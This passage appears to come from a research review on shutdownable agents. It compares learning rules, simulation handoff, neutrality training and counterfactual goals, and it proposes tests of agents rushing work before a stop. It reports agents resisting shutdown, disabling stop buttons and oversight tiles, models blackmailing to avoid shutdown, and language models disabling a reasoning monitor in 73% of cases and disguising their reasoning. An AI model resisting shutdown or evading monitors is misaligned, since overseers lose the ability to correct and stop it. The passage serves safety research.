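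This is good evidence that adding continuation value can make a learning agent more patient, but the cutoffs existed only in training, so it doesn't show how an agent that expects a real stop would act. The agent also has to learn the continuation value from experience. If training always started the file-clearing agent at the beginning and cut it off after four steps, it would never see the reward of 15 and would have no continuation value to add. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states. With bootstrapping, their Hopper agent learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200.

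### Learning rules that ignore an interruption

People can also interrupt an agent by overriding its actions while the episode continues. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. It showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore such interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa takes them into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that depend on its policy.

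Q-learning aims for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ a possible next action. The equation assumes the best next action even if an overseer is going to replace it. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfying it is optimal for a version of the environment with no overrides. Without discounting, the file-clearing agent would value the careful job at 15 whatever the stop hazard, just as Holtman's interlock agent does. It would get there through its learning rule, without any planning world.

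Evolution strategies and other methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward find the policy that is best given the overrides. An agent trained this way would value the careful job at 8.86 when the hazard is 10%, and would delete the files. It may also have an incentive to disable an off switch in advance, or to avoid actions that would trigger an override.

Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does, if designers make it update from the action the agent chose. If it instead updates from the action the overseer made it take, it ignores an override of the present action but accounts for later ones. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that this second version tries to disable an off switch. In the file-clearing case, this version would value the careful job at 15 × 0.9^4 = 9.84, so it would hurry too.

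In 2017, Leike and colleagues found a similar split between algorithms. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while advantage actor-critic (A2C) learned to resist it. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another predicts their reward. Leike and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns from the policy it is currently following. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the result, because one version of Sarsa learns from its current policy and still ignores overrides.

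The proof for Q-learning doesn't guarantee patience before a permanent stop. If the agent can see that somebody has pressed the button, and the override then lasts until the episode ends, the agent, like an interlock agent, never gets experience of working after a press. Its estimate for that work therefore stays at its initial value, and if that value is zero, the careful job is again worth 8.86.

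Thornley and colleagues add that the approach doesn't work with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and A2C. They also warn that an agent never rewarded for avoiding shutdown may still try to avoid it in deployment. Langlois and Everitt caution that an agent trained to ignore modifications won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

### Moving the agent into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes that when someone presses the stop button, software disconnects the agent from its robot body and connects it to a simulation of the same task, where it continues to earn reward. People can then move the real robot to safety.

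Releasing the agent takes two stages because the agent could otherwise learn that it loses reward while returning to work. First, a frozen copy controls the robot while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Once the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has observed, the original takes over the robot again.

The file-clearing agent would finish the careful job on simulated servers and receive its 15, so it would have no reason to hurry. An imperfect match between the simulation and the real task could still prevent haste, as partial compensation can, but the match would have to be much closer to make the agent indifferent to the button. Riedl and Harrison warn that if the simulated task is easier than the real one, the agent may learn to disable itself to enter the simulation.

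In one test grid, an agent received a reward of 10 per step in the cell where it worked and lost 1 per step anywhere else. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that the agent could disable. An agent trained without any presses earned 9,967 in a trial of 1,000 steps. When the person began pressing the button after training, the agent's total fell to 5,655, but it did not disable the button.

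An agent can thus ignore a stop simply because it finished learning before it encountered one. For the same reason, a fixed file-clearing agent trained without stops would do the careful job. Problems arise when the agent keeps learning or when people can tell it about a stop in words.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown times

Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shutdown times, the property from which Thornley derives Neutrality+. The agents collect coins in a small grid before a set shutdown time, which they can postpone by stepping on a button. Each agent runs through the same grid many times but can't tell one run from another. In run number i, it receives the following reward for a coin of value c:

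λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and was set at 0.9 in the experiments. If the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths twice in a row, a third long run earns 0.9 times c/m, and a short run earns 1.11 times c/m. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

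They trained their agents with a tabular version of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. Cullen and colleagues later used neural networks and larger sets of grids, 976 for training and 200 separate ones for testing. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

Both papers measure *neutrality* by how randomly the agent chooses a length, with 1 meaning an even split between two lengths. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

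| Agent | Neutrality after ordinary training | Neutrality after neutral training | Usefulness after ordinary training | Usefulness after neutral training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, one grid | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

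The training worked as intended, and the agents still chose randomly on grids and prompts they had not seen. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the neutral PPO and A2C agents were also more useful on new grids. They suspect that random choice kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

Neither measure detects haste. An agent gets the top usefulness score if it takes a small coin when it has little time left and a large coin when it has more. By that standard, the file-clearing agent should delete everything immediately if shutdown is due at step three. The PPO and A2C agents could see how much time they had left, but taking a coin early did no damage that people might have wanted to prevent. Thornley and colleagues also intend their method to be compatible with speed, and note that designers can make these agents prefer finishing sooner with an ordinary discount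 factor.

### Rewarding an agent as though it had refused

Hudson's experiments come closest to counterfactual planning. His transformed goal uses a learned prediction of what each action would achieve if the agent refused to be stopped, and this prediction serves the same purpose as Holtman's planning world.

That prediction requires examples of work that continues after a stop signal, and Holtman's interlock agent never gathers them. Hudson obtains them by letting agents refuse to stop during training. He also suggests that agents that accept the stop during training should only sometimes be stopped, so that the predictor keeps receiving such examples.

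In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two shutdown tiles to reach a target worth 32. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless it first pushed a button to disable that tile. One tile was a designated channel, whose signals the agent was meant to accept, though most versions of the agent could refuse them. Hudson compared the transformed goal with four alternatives and trained each version 64 times.

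When the designated tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown in 89% or 92% of runs, depending on whether the other tile was also active. This is about as often as the signal arrived. Under every alternative, agents accepted a shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs. When agents could not refuse a shutdown, they disabled the designated tile in 63% to 80% of runs, so making acceptance compulsory led them to resist earlier. When neither tile was active, agents with the transformed goal always reached the target.

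In Hudson's second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit usually triggered a goal update that made them stop collecting unripe fruit. Agents that had to accept the update learned to delay it by avoiding supervised fruit. In the grids with the most fruit, they took about ten steps on average to receive the update, compared with about two for agents with the transformed goal. The experiment included no irreversible work that the agents could rush to finish before the update.

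A change to the first experiment would measure haste. Suppose the designers removed the other tile and discounting, put a prize of 10 in front of the designated tile and a prize of 15 behind it, and ended the episode as soon as the agent took either prize. With the original goal, an agent that could neither refuse the signal nor disable the tile would value the far prize at 1.50 and take the near one. With the transformed goal, the agent should head for the far prize, even though a stop would usually prevent it from arriving.

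Hudson notes that an agent may accept updates and still do significant damage before anyone can request one. An acceptance rate of 92% does not measure that damage.

### What tests of language models measure

Most shutdown tests on language models examine whether the model resists. Hudson cites 2025 work by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that models may resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Cullen and colleagues list the same work, along with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, among experiments in which leading models resisted shutdown in artificial settings. These tests don't show whether a model that interferes with its shutdown would work carefully or rush if it couldn't interfere.

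Cullen and colleagues gave their Llama models 100 prompts with a choice about human oversight. In one example, leaving the overseer alone meant a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer reduced the chance of an early shutdown to 25% but also cut the payoffs to 8 and 30 coins. Models with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and models with neutral training in 47%.

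The ordinary choice is to use the influence, because it raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5. An agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never use it, because doing so yields fewer coins at either shutdown time. So 47% is an improvement, but it is close to what a coin toss would produce. The model may have learned to choose at random whenever shutdown comes up. Thornley and colleagues reply to this worry that choosing randomly between known lengths need not lead to random resistance when outcomes are uncertain. The 47% figure gives that reply little support. The prompts also offered no quick alternative to careful work, so the results don't show whether the model would rush.

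Hudson tested a language-model version of his transformation using only instructions. He gave three models programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. He also told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected cheating, shut them down before they could submit any code. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases on average when given the option. When they were instructed to act as though they would disable it but not actually do so, that figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

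This shows that current models can follow a counterfactual instruction, but the prompt directly prohibited the behavior that fell from 73% to 1%. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to make compliance more robust, and leaves that for later work. Any shutdown would also have come before the models could submit anything, so they had no chance to finish something harmful first.

None of these tests evaluates Holtman's design. A language model has no separate planning world from which designers could remove a stop signal. If a prompt announces a shutdown, the announcement can influence everything the model writes, even if the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore it. A model that waits may have left the stop out of its reasoning, but it may also have followed a general instruction to be careful or overlooked the deadline.

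Designers could build a planning world around a language model. The model would predict only how each action changes the files, and an ordinary program would compare plans in which the agent never halts. This would test whether the model reintroduces the stop through its predictions, for instance by predicting that actions have no effect after the stop button is pressed.

### Varying the announced stop time

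A direct test of haste would give an agent the file-clearing job on simulated servers, with the usual rewards, and vary only what it learns about the coming stop. The agent would be unable to influence the stop. Some runs would replace the stop with a deadline in the task itself, such as the company scrapping the servers.

Four kinds of agent would then produce different patterns:

| What the agent learns | Ordinary planner | Agent that plans as if no stop will come | Impatient agent, discount factor 0.9 | Agent that overlooks deadlines |
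| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing will stop it | waits | waits | hurries | waits |
| People will stop it after step three | hurries | waits | hurries | waits |
| People will stop it after step ten | waits | waits | hurries | waits |
| People may stop it, with a 10% chance per step | hurries | waits | hurries | waits |
| The company will scrap the servers after step three | hurries | hurries | hurries | waits |

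The server deadline is needed to tell a patient agent from one that can't use dates. Without the run that has no stop, an agent that is always impatient could seem to be rushing because of the stop.

Changing the chance of a stop at each step while keeping the possible stop times the same would help identify a neutral agent. An ordinary planner should switch from waiting to hurrying as that chance rises from 2% to 20%. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ should make the same choice at both levels, because it ignores how likely each stop time is. It should still respond if the stop is certain to come at step three, because then only one shutdown time is possible.

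Experimenters would have to record when the agent deletes the files, not just whether it does, to catch a last-moment rush. They should also put a mistake on the list in some runs and count how often a person has time to find it, which measures the harm from haste more directly than the agent's reward does. In separate runs, the agent could give up some reward to disable the button, which would show whether training that reduces resistance leaves haste unchanged.

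Experiments with language models would need many runs and several wordings for each condition. If about half of the runs end in quick deletion, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 runs per condition. That is enough to distinguish a difference of 20 points from chance, but not one of 5. The prompts shouldn't mention patience or tell the model to disregard the stop, except in runs that test that instruction. Even with neutral prompts, a model might respond to signs that the test is artificial by waiting, as the experimenters seem to want.
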